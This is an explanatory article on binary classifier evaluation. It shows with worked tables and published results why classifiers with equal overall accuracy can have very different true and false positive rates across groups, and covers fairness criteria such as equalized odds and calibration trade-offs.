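# Why two classifiers with the same accuracy can have very different error rates across groups

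## Classifiers, error rates and groups

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes. Today it is usually a program that has learned from examples. Hospitals use classifiers to pick out patients who may have a disease, banks use them to pick out payments that may be fraud, and police forces use them to judge whether two photographs show the same face. A classifier is usually summarized by its overall accuracy, which is the share of cases it classifies correctly in a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. Because accuracy is an average over everyone in the test set, it can hide how well the classifier works for a small group. Two classifiers with the same overall accuracy can therefore differ widely in how many true cases they miss, or how many false alarms they raise, within one group of people. Measuring these two kinds of error separately for each group reveals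 the difference.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, where a higher score means that the case is more likely to be positive, and then flag every case whose score is above a fixed threshold. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, illustrates this with the body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. A doctor who treats everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using the index as a classifier. This classifier is crude, and its errors are unevenly distributed because the index tends to overstate the risk for tall people. Learned scores usually estimate the probability that a case is positive. A threshold of 0.5 then makes sense if false alarms and missed positives are equally harmful, and a higher threshold if false alarms are more harmful.

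"Positive" means the class a classifier is built to detect, whether or not that class is desirable. In hiring, the positive class is usually the desirable one, so a false negative is a denied opportunity. When a classifier predicts loan defaults, the positive class is people who default, so a false positive is the denied opportunity.

A medical example puts numbers to the terms. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained three classifiers on a large American health survey to pick out people who had ever misused prescription opioids. The test set held 1,937 people, of whom 226 had reported misuse. At a threshold of 0.5 the most accurate classifier produced these counts:

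| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (actual positives) | 87 true positives | 139 false negatives | 226 |
| No misuse (actual negatives) | 119 false positives | 1,592 true negatives | 1,711 |

All the basic measures are calculated from these four counts. The last column of the next table shows the results for the same kind of classifier after the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.33.

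| Measure | Definition | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | share of all cases that the classifier gets right | 86.7% | 83.6% |
| Base rate | share of positives in the population or group | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | share of actual positives that the classifier flags | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | share of actual positives that it misses (1 minus the TPR) | 61.5% | 48.7% |
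| False positive rate (FPR) | share of actual negatives that it wrongly flags | 7.0% | 12.1% |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are actually positive | 42.2% | 35.9% |

With the lower threshold, the classifier found 29 more people with a history of misuse and raised 88 more false alarms. Accuracy fell by three points, but many doctors would prefer this version.

Precision is the share of flagged people who are truly positive, whereas the TPR, FNR and FPR are shares of the people who are truly positive or truly negative. Precision therefore depends heavily on the base rate. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with the TPR fixed at 80% and the FPR at 10%, in which precision is 88.9% when half of the cases are positive and 0.8% when one in a thousand is. Medical papers tend to write "sensitivity" for the TPR, "specificity" for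 1 minus the FPR, "prevalence" for the base rate and "positive predictive value" for precision. Computer scientists often write "recall" for the TPR.

### Who bears each error

In the opioid example, a miss harms the patient. Washton and Toma argue that it can delay help during a critical window and that the worst result, an overdose, is largely irreversible, while a false alarm typically leads to an extra assessment. They therefore weighted a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm in training. Even so, at the 0.5 threshold the classifier missed more than six in ten of the cases it should have flagged.

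When police use face recognition to match, say, a picture from a bank's camera to a picture on file, the person most directly harmed by an error is usually the one falsely matched, the false positive. If the software misses a true match, an offender may go unidentified, which harms victims and the public. If it reports a false match, the police have an innocent person's name. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed the wrong man over a check fraud after such a match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and in November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to go ahead. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports on a woman who spent six months in jail; her complaint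 alleges that police in North Dakota treated a face match as enough for an arrest, without corroborating evidence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

These cases show the harm a false positive can do, but they provide little evidence of how often the software produces one or in which groups. In each case, a person also had to act on the match. According to the man's complaint, police policy in Florence treated a match only as a lead to investigate.

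### Why accuracy fails for a rare class

If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a rule that labels every patient "negative" is right about 900 of them. Its accuracy is 90%, but its true positive rate (TPR) is zero because it finds none of the patients who have the disease. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox, and it happens because accuracy weights each class by its size. When positives are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how the rule does on the negatives.

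The opioid survey comes close to this textbook case. A rule that flagged nobody would be right about 1,711 of the 1,937 people in the test set, an accuracy of 88.3%. That beats all three of the classifiers that Washton and Toma trained, which scored 86.7%, 85.1% and 83.6%. Baygin and colleagues constructed a starker example with 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive. A screening classifier that finds 80 of the 100, at the price of 495 false alarms, is 94.9% accurate, and the always-negative rule is 99.0% accurate. Anyone who chose between the two on accuracy alone would choose the useless one. (Balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight, puts them in the opposite order.)

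Training can produce a classifier that flags almost no one. As *Classification* explains, the most accurate possible rule flags a case only when the probability that it is positive exceeds one half. If positives are rare and the evidence in each case is weak, no case may reach that threshold, and the most accurate rule then flags no one.

In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) tested four standard learning methods on a million artificial bank records, which other researchers had generated from real bank data. Fraud made up 1.1% of the records. Before the data were rebalanced, three of the methods reached 99% accuracy with a TPR that rounds to 0.00, and one of those three never flagged a single case. The fourth was only 93% accurate but caught 34% of the fraud, although just 5% of its flags were correct.

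### Groups, cells and two kinds of imbalance

A group is a set of people or examples that share an attribute, such as sex, age or skin tone. A cell is one group combined with one class. Two groups, A and B, and two classes give four cells: the positives of A, the negatives of A, the positives of B and the negatives of B. Papers on spurious correlations, which are patterns that link an attribute to a class in the training data but not in general, often call a cell a "group". In those papers, "worst-group accuracy" means the lowest accuracy in any cell.

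A data set can be imbalanced by class or by group. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the two separately because they affect a classifier differently. Under class imbalance, one class is much more common than the other, and the classifier becomes too ready to predict the common class for everybody. Under group imbalance, which the paper calls "attribute imbalance", some groups are much rarer than others, and the classifier becomes less confident about cases from the rare groups. Either can occur alone. A medical data set with equal numbers of men and women, 10% of each sick, has only class imbalance. A data set with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, but only 5% women, has only group imbalance.

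Neither term covers a difference in base rates between groups. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls this "prevalence imbalance" and treats it and unequal group sizes as distinct sources of gaps between groups.

Class imbalance and group imbalance compound each other. In a test set of 10,000 cases, with 10% in group B and a base rate of 10% in both groups, group B has 100 positives, or 1% of the test set. A classifier that misses all 100 is only one percentage point less accurate than an otherwise identical classifier that finds them all, and it can make up that difference with a slightly lower false positive rate in group A.

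The bank records show the same thing at a larger scale. Yalcin and colleagues divided the customers at age 50 and counted the cells in the 900,000 records that they used for training:

| | Fraud | Not fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 1,332 | 37,062 | 38,394 |
| Under 50 | 8,594 | 853,012 | 861,606 |

Fraud by older customers is the smallest cell by a wide margin, at 0.15% of the records. About 3.5% of the older customers' records are fraud, against 1.0% of the younger customers'. If both groups had the overall rate of 1.1%, the cell would hold only about 420 cases. The positives of a small group are usually the smallest cell when the positive class is rare, but a small group in which most people are positive has even fewer negatives. Yalcin and colleagues kept 100,000 records for the test, with the same proportions, which leaves roughly 150 cases of fraud by older customers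 on which to measure a TPR.

Cells this small are common in research data. Yang and colleagues assembled 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. Nine have examples in every cell, and in seven of those the smallest cell holds less than 3% of the training examples. In one collection of 167,093 chest X-rays, the smallest cell holds 506.

Scarcity matters in training as well as in testing. Ma and colleagues describe a classifier that applies one rule to both groups. If group B's positives make up a tiny share of the training data, the other three combinations of group and label mainly determine the boundary between positive and negative. The classifier can then label many of group B's positives as negative, which lowers that group's TPR. A larger sample does not fix this by itself, because the problem is the share of the data that group B's positives make up.

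### Equalized odds

To compare error rates across groups, researchers need a definition of "the same". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, supplied the one that most later work uses. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its prediction is independent of group once the true class is known. Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the true class and A for the group, with 1 standing for "positive". For two groups and two classes the condition is then

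P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

The equation requires equal TPRs when y = 1 and equal FPRs when y = 0. A classifier that meets this condition can still flag one group more often than the other, but only because their base rates differ. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists "separation", "error rate balance" and "disparate mistreatment" among the names for this condition.

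Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker form, equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPRs. In their lending example, where repayment is the positive class, people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to. The condition does not restrict how people who would default are treated. Equal opportunity is reasonable where the main harm is a missed positive, as in disease screening, but a poor fit where the main harm comes from false positives. *Machine learning fairness notions* gives the example of a classifier that predicts which employees to fire, where a false positive means a good worker loses their job. The same problem arises with wrongful arrests. A face recognition system could find true matches equally often in every group, and so satisfy equal opportunity, but still produce most of its false matches in one group.

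A classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still be bad. The always-negative rule satisfies it, with a TPR and an FPR of zero in every group, so the level of the error rates matters as well as the gap between them. A gap also doesn't prove that the classifier was trained badly. As *Classification* explains, when base rates differ between groups, even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates in them. Critics of equalized odds therefore object that forcing the rates to match can mean worse predictions for some group than the data allow. *Classification* responds that unequal error rates still show who is harmed by the mistakes, and that measuring them gives decision makers a reason to collect better data.

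## The arithmetic of equal accuracy

Equalized odds compares the error rates of individual cells, where a cell is one group with one true label. Overall accuracy is one minus the average of those rates, weighted by cell size. A large difference in error rate between two classifiers in a small cell therefore changes accuracy very little, and a small opposite difference in a large cell can offset it.

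### Accuracy as an average over cells

Take one group, g, with base rate π_g. A share π_g of its members are positive, and the classifier gets a fraction TPR_g of them right. The remaining share, 1 − π_g, are negative, and the classifier gets a fraction 1 − FPR_g of those right. The accuracy within the group is the sum of the two parts:

accuracy_g = π_g TPR_g + (1 − π_g)(1 − FPR_g).

If group g makes up a share w_g of the test set, overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by those shares:

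accuracy = Σ_g w_g [π_g TPR_g + (1 − π_g)(1 − FPR_g)].

The formula is exact, and it weights each cell's error rate by the cell's share of the test set, which is w_g π_g for the positives of group g and w_g (1 − π_g) for the negatives. If the error rate in one cell changes, overall accuracy therefore changes by that amount times the cell's share. In Yalcin and colleagues' bank records, a classifier that missed every fraud by an older customer would lose only 0.15 points of accuracy, and it could make up that loss by lowering the false positive rate among younger customers by 0.16 points.

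The formula also shows why a group's accuracy depends on its base rate. Accuracy rises with the base rate if the TPR is higher than 1 − FPR, falls if it is lower, and stays constant if the two are equal, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes. In the example from Baygin and colleagues, accuracy rises from 85.0% to 90.0% as positives become rarer, even though precision falls sharply. A classifier with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 3% in each of two groups satisfies equalized odds, but it is 94.3% accurate in the group where 10% are positive and 88.9% accurate in the group where 30% are.

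### Three classifiers with 570 errors each

The reverse case, equal accuracy with unequal error rates, is easiest to see in an invented example. A test set holds 10,000 patients, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 10% of each group have a disease. Three classifiers make these errors:

| | Cases | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed positives in A | 900 | 270 | 252 | 270 |
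| False alarms in A | 8,100 | 243 | 162 | 243 |
| Missed positives in B | 100 | 30 | 75 | 57 |
| False alarms in B | 900 | 27 | 81 | 0 |
| All errors | 10,000 | 570 | 570 | 570 |

With 570 errors in 10,000 cases, each classifier is 94.3% accurate. Their error rates are far apart:

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR in A | 70% | 72% | 70% |
| FPR in A | 3% | 2% | 3% |
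| TPR in B | 70% | 25% | 43% |
| FPR in B | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Accuracy in A | 94.3% | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy in B | 94.3% | 84.4% | 94.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% |

Classifier 1 has the same error rates in both groups. Classifier 2 does slightly better than classifier 1 in A and much worse in B, where it misses three of every four sick patients and raises three times as many false alarms. Its flags are also less reliable in B, where 25 of the 106 people it flags are sick (24% precision), than in A, where 648 of 810 are sick (80% precision).

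The cell weights account for the tie. This is what happens to accuracy if a hospital replaces classifier 1 with classifier 2:

| Cell | Share of test set | Change in error rate | Change in errors | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives of A | 9% | 2 points lower | −18 | +0.18 points |
| Negatives of A | 81% | 1 point lower | −81 | +0.81 points |
| Positives of B | 1% | 45 points higher | +45 | −0.45 points |
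| Negatives of B | 9% | 6 points higher | +54 | −0.54 points |
| Total | 100% | | 0 | 0 |

The 45-point fall in B's TPR lowers overall accuracy by 0.45 points, and the extra false alarms in B lower it by another 0.54. These 99 additional errors in B are offset exactly by 99 fewer in A. Most of the reduction in A comes from its healthy members, where each percentage point of error equals 81 cases. Group A gains about one correct answer per hundred people, while group B loses about ten.

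Reporting accuracy separately for each group would expose classifier 2, which scores 95.4% in A and 84.4% in B, but not classifier 3. Classifiers 1 and 3 make the same number of each kind of error in group A. In group B both make 57 errors, for an accuracy of 94.3%, but classifier 1 misses 30 sick people and raises 27 false alarms, while classifier 3 misses 57 and raises none. The TPR in B is therefore 70% for classifier 1 and 43% for classifier 3.

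In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) give two examples of groups with equal accuracy but different errors. In the first, a lender has four applicants, two men and two women, and one man and one woman would repay. A classifier that approves both men and rejects both women is 50% accurate for each sex, but it wrongly approves a man and wrongly rejects a woman. In the second, a hospital triage system is 85% accurate in every group. Its errors in one group are all routine cases rated as urgent, which lead to some unnecessary appointments, while its errors in another are all emergencies rated as routine, which put patients in danger.

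Whether classifier 3 is worse than classifier 1 for group B depends on how much harm each type of error does. In screening for a serious disease, classifier 3 is almost certainly worse. In a police face search, where a false alarm can put an innocent person in jail, members of B might well prefer classifier 3. Accuracy doesn't help with this choice because it counts both types of error equally.

Classifiers 2 and 3 are even harder to tell apart by their totals. Each misses 327 positives and raises 243 false alarms over the whole test set, so their four overall counts are identical, and so is any measure calculated from them, including precision and balanced accuracy (82.3%, compared with 83.5% for classifier 1). But one detects 25% of the sick people in B and the other detects 43%.

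### The largest gap that equal accuracy allows

How bad can a cell be if all that anyone knows is the overall accuracy? Suppose the test set has N cases and the classifier gets a share e of them wrong, which makes eN errors. A cell with a share m of the data has mN cases. The errors inside the cell cannot exceed the total number of errors, eN, and they cannot exceed the size of the cell, mN. Dividing the smaller of these two numbers by mN gives the highest possible error rate in the cell:

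error rate in the cell ≤ min(1, e/m).

When the cell is no larger than the overall error, the bound is 1 and every case in the cell could be wrong. The three classifiers have an overall error of 5.7%, which allows the following:

| Part of the test set | Share | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives of A | 81% | 7.0% |
| Positives of A | 9% | 63.3% |
| Negatives of B | 9% | 63.3% |
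| Positives of B | 1% | 100% |
| All of group B | 10% | 57.0% |

An accuracy of 94.3% limits the error rate among the healthy members of A but not among the sick members of B. A classifier with that accuracy could miss all 100 of them and still make 470 errors on everyone else. To guarantee a TPR of at least 70% in B from overall accuracy alone, a hospital would need an accuracy of at least 99.7%, or at most 30 errors in 10,000 cases.

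The bound also limits how much the errors of two equally accurate classifiers can differ in one cell. The difference is largest when one makes no errors there and the other makes as many as the bound allows. In this example, the TPR in B can be anything from 0% to 100%.

Dividing by a group's share of the population is a standard step in learning theory. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) uses it to turn a guarantee about the whole population into one about a single group's error rate. The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups.

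*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a classifier always gives the same answer to the same case, its error rate on the worst fraction α of the data is exactly min(1, e/α), where e is its overall error rate. The worst fraction consists of the cases with the highest loss, whatever they have in common. A classifier with 90% accuracy is therefore wrong on every case in its worst 10%, because those are the cases it got wrong. For a group of the same size chosen beforehand, the formula gives only the maximum possible error rate.

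Two such classifiers with equal accuracy always score the same on their worst fraction of cases, whatever that fraction is. Someone who uses this measure to look for neglected people therefore can't see the difference between classifiers 1, 2 and 3 without first defining group B.

Classifiers with the same overall TPR can also have very different TPRs within groups, because the overall TPR is an average over groups, weighted by each group's share of the positives. Group B has 10% of the positives. A classifier that found 700 of the 900 sick people in A and none of the 100 in B would have an overall TPR of 70%, the same as classifier 1.

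*Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which 90% of the positives belong to a large subgroup with a true positive rate (TPR) of 95%, and the other 10% belong to a small subgroup with a TPR of 10%. The overall TPR is 86.5%, but it would be 52.5% if the two subgroups counted equally.

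Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023) measured how strongly the largest subgroup affects balanced accuracy in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*. In each of 16 data sets with many classes, they merged the rarer classes into a single positive class, so they knew which subgroup each positive came from. They made each subgroup half the size of the one before, trained classifiers, and compared the score on the full test set with the score when only one subgroup supplied the positives. Across the data sets, balanced accuracy on the full test set had a correlation of 0.97 with balanced accuracy for the largest subgroup and 0.56 with that for the smallest. Some of this difference is inevitable, because the halving leaves about half of all positives in the largest subgroup. But real subgroups are often at least as unequal in size, and balanced accuracy, which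 gives the two classes equal weight, does not correct for unequal subgroup sizes within a class.

### Changing the test set

The tie between classifiers 1 and 2 holds for one mix of patients. If the test set had 5,000 people from each group, with the same error rates and base rates, classifier 1 would still be 94.3% accurate and classifier 2 would be 89.9% accurate. In general classifier 2 loses 0.11 points for every percentage point of B in the test set:

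| Share of group B | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| 5% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| 10% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 25% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 94.3% | 89.9% |

A hospital would rank classifier 2 first on overall accuracy if fewer than 10% of its patients were from group B, and second if more than 10% were. At exactly 10%, the two classifiers tie.

Classifiers 1 and 3 have the same overall accuracy whatever share of people are in B, because both are 94.3% accurate in each group. Their accuracies would differ if the base rate in B changed. If 30% of the people in B were sick, classifier 1 would be 88.9% accurate there and classifier 3 would be 82.9% accurate. If 5% were sick, classifier 3 would be more accurate, at 97.2% compared with 95.7%, but it would still miss more than half of the sick people.

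Often the test set contains none of the group in question. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, works out when a ranking could flip in that situation. The difference between two models on the full population is a weighted average of their differences on the part the test covers and the part it leaves out. Suppose that a model leads on the part that the test covers. It loses the lead on the full population if the difference between the models shifts against it, from the covered part to the missing part, by more than

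(lead on the covered part) / (share of the population left out).

On a test set drawn only from group A, classifier 2 leads by 1.1 points. If group B is 10% of the real population, that lead has to fall by more than 11 points between A and B for the overall ranking to flip. It falls by exactly 11, from 1.1 points ahead to 9.9 points behind, so the two classifiers tie overall. If B were half of the population, a fall of 2.2 points would be enough for a tie. Calculating this threshold requires no data from B, so a hospital can work out how far classifier 2 would have to fall behind in B before testing anyone there, but it has to test people in B to learn whether classifier 2 does fall that far behind.

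Li also checked how much benchmarks leave out and whether the omissions change how models rank. Of ten widely used benchmarks, seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of their source population, counted in the unit each one evaluates. One of these tests how well models predict links between word meanings in WordNet, a dictionary-like database. Li restored its missing entries and compared six models, and one of the 15 pairs swapped rank. The swap disappeared when Li reweighted the restored entries to be as well connected in the training data as the original ones. So swaps can happen in real data, but this is weak evidence that they are common.

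Li's comparison used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly drawn positive gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative. If one classifier is more accurate than another in every group, it is also more accurate in every mixture of those groups, as long as the cases within each group stay the same. This isn't always true of AUROC, because it also compares positives from one group with negatives from another. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) compared 35 methods of estimating how uncertain a language model's answers are, which makes 595 pairs. In 66 of the pairs, one method had the higher AUROC on each of four tasks but the lower one on some mixture of them.

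Reweighting the classes can also change published results. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well AI models judge the urgency of a patient's condition on a four-level scale. Giving the four levels equal weight lowered every model's accuracy and moved some models up to three places in the ranking. Leaving out one source of cases at a time shifted individual scores by up to 13.5 points. The overall ranking stayed similar, so the composition of the test affected the scores more than the order of the models.

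In image classification, the Waterbirds data set shows how much average accuracy can depend on the choice of weights. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test images, each type of bird appears equally often on both. For average accuracy, the researchers weighted the four combinations of bird and background by their shares of the training set, where the typical combinations dominate. A standard neural network's average accuracy by this method was 97.3%, while its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%.

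Yang and colleagues later trained standard networks on the same data and reported an average accuracy of 84.1% on the test set and 69.1% in the worst cell. The two teams trained separate networks, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But Yang and colleagues' networks did better in the worst cell and 13 points worse on average, which is hard to explain unless the weights used to average the cells account for much of the difference.

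### Possible gaps and actual gaps

Sagawa and colleagues' experiment also contains a real pair like classifiers 1 and 2. They trained a second network to minimize the error in the worst cell instead of the average error. Its average accuracy was 97.4%, compared with 97.3% for the standard network, but its accuracy in the worst cell was 76.9%, compared with 60.0%. The smallest cell, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. If that was the worst cell for both networks, the 17-point gap between them changes the weighted average by only 0.2 points.

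Language models show similar differences when the "groups" are subjects instead of people. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared 15 models on about 33,000 English questions. Among pairs whose overall accuracy differed by no more than five points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points. Within individual subjects, the typical pair had an average absolute gap of 4.70 points. Some of that gap is chance, because each subject has fewer questions than the whole test. Even so, 29.5% of all model pairs reversed order between science questions and questions about art and sports.

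These examples confirm that the gaps exist outside invented tables, but they do not show how common the gaps are. Waterbirds is a deliberately skewed data set, and a difference between subjects is not a difference between groups of people. The arithmetic does not show it either, because a classifier with 94.3% accuracy can have a TPR of 25% or 70% in group B, and the formula does not make either value more likely. How often equally accurate classifiers differ this much depends on the data and on how they are trained, and only tests of trained classifiers can measure it.

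## Theory: gaps that are forced and gaps that are learned

Some differences in error rates between groups follow from the groups' base rates and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect training method. Others arise because one part of the training data outweighs another, and a different mix would shrink them. A single classifier can have both kinds.

### Gaps forced by unequal base rates

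Precision, the TPR and the FPR all come from the same few counts, so they cannot vary independently. Take a group of N people with base rate π. The classifier finds π × TPR × N true positives and raises (1 − π) × FPR × N false alarms. If its precision is 60%, every 60 true positives come with 40 false alarms. In general the number of false alarms is the number of true positives times (1 − precision)/precision, which gives

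(1 − π) × FPR = π × TPR × (1 − precision)/precision.

Dividing both sides by 1 − π isolates the false positive rate:

FPR = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × TPR.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that if two groups have different base rates and a classifier has the same precision in both, its TPR and FPR cannot both be equal across the groups.

Suppose the TPR and precision are both 60% in two groups, and the base rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. The last two factors of the formula multiply to 0.4 in both groups. The first factor is 0.25 in A and 0.111 in B, so the FPR is 10% in A and 4.4% in B. A healthy member of A is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy member of B.

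The gap can move from one measure to another while accuracy stays the same. In the next table, each group has 1,000 people. One classifier keeps precision equal across groups, as above, and the other keeps the TPR and FPR equal (to within rounding error).

| | Equal precision: A | Equal precision: B | Equal error rates: A | Equal error rates: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
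| True positives | 120 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| False alarms | 80 | 40 | 56 | 64 |
| TPR | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| FPR | 10.0% | 4.4% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 68% | 48% |

Each classifier misses 120 positives and raises 120 false alarms among the 2,000 people, so both are 88% accurate. With the classifier that equalizes error rates, a flagged member of B is much less likely to be an actual positive than a flagged member of A.

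Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were numerically correct. In the data, which cover 6,150 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The first factor of the formula is therefore 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal precision and equal TPRs, the FPR would be 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

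Chouldechova also calculated that removing the FPR gap while keeping precision equal across groups at its observed level of 59% would require the tool to miss about 70% of the black defendants who go on to reoffend. Letting precision differ somewhat between the groups, for example by setting different thresholds, allows many more combinations of error rates, and Chouldechova considers this the better option in at least some cases.

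### The same conflict for calibrated scores

The relation above concerns a classifier at one threshold. A similar result holds for the scores themselves. A score is calibrated if, among cases given a score of 30%, about 30% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

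- The score is calibrated within each group.
- The positives of both groups have the same average score.
- The negatives of both groups have the same average score.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The reason takes a few lines. Let y be the average score of the positives and x the average score of the negatives. If the score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate, so

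π y + (1 − π) x = π, which rearranges to (1 − π) x = π (1 − y).

If two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Suppose the base rates are 20% and 10%, and negatives average a score of 10% in both groups. Calibration then requires positives to average 60% in the first group and 10% in the second, so the score would not separate the sick from the healthy in the second group.

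Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The results apply to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement.

Neither result alone determines what happens to the TPR and FPR under a single threshold on a calibrated score, because precision at that threshold can still differ between the groups. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, shows how the two rates compare between groups under two assumptions. The first is that a given score means the same risk in both groups, with higher scores meaning higher risk. The second is that the ratio of one group's members to the other's rises with the score. The group with the higher base rate then has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR at every threshold that leaves some people on each side. Both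 classifiers in the table above have equal TPRs across groups, so neither could come from a single threshold on such a score.

Camp also showed that either the ratio of the two groups' false negative rates is at least the ratio of their base rates, or the ratio of their false positive rates is at least the ratio of their shares of negatives. If the base rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B, then B's false negative rate must be at least twice A's, or A's false positive rate must be at least 1.125 times B's. The COMPAS scores roughly meet both assumptions, and at ProPublica's threshold both gaps exceed these minimums.

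### An identity that links the gaps to squared error

These results show that some gap must exist, but they do not show how an improvement in one measure affects the others. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation that does. It applies to any score that is globally calibrated, meaning calibrated over the whole population though not necessarily within each group. In words:

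mean squared error × difference in group make-up = error imbalance among positives + error imbalance among negatives + miscalibration within groups.

Each term on the right is a gap between the groups multiplied by a weight. With group A as the group of interest, the terms are these:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | average of (outcome − score)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 | none |
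| Difference in group make-up | A's share of all positives minus A's share of all negatives | none |
| Error imbalance among positives | average score of A's positives minus that of B's positives | share of people who are positive × p(1 − p) |
| Error imbalance among negatives | average score of A's negatives minus that of B's negatives | share of people who are negative × p(1 − p) |
| Miscalibration at each score, summed over scores | share of A's people with that score who are positive, minus the same share for B | share of people with that score × p(1 − p) |

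Here p is A's share of the people in question, such as all the positives. Elzayn and Goldin call the left-hand side the "total unfairness budget". Their proof starts from the covariance between group and outcome, which measures how much the two vary together. Subtracting the covariance between group and score leaves the miscalibration term, because a globally calibrated score equals the average outcome among people with that score. The covariance between group and score then splits into a part within each class, which is the error imbalance, and a part between the classes. With only two classes, the remaining terms simplify to the squared error times the difference in group make-up.

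If the imbalance and miscalibration terms are all zero, the left-hand side must be zero too, so either the score is perfect or the base rates are equal. This is Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem.

The identity covers yes-or-no classifiers as well. Give every flagged person a score equal to the overall precision, and every unflagged person a score equal to the share of positives among the unflagged. In the example of 2,000 people, these scores are 60% and 7.1% for both classifiers. The mean squared error is 0.0918 for both. Group A has 66.7% of the positives and 47.1% of the negatives, a difference of 0.196, so the budget is 0.0180. The two classifiers divide it differently:

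| | Equal precision | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Error imbalance (gaps in TPR and FPR) | 0.0062 | −0.0001 |
| Miscalibration (gaps in precision and in the share of positives among the unflagged) | 0.0118 | 0.0181 |
| Total | 0.0180 | 0.0180 |

For a given population, two classifiers with equal squared error therefore have the same total unfairness, but it can be divided differently among the terms. A change to the classifier that raises its squared error also raises the total.

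Equal accuracy is a weaker constraint, because classifiers with the same accuracy can have different total budgets. On these 2,000 people, a rule that flags nobody makes 300 errors and is 85% accurate. A classifier that finds 180 of the 300 positives and raises 180 false alarms also makes 300 errors. The budget is 0.0250 for the rule and 0.0197 for the classifier. The rule has no gap in TPR or FPR, so its whole budget is miscalibration.

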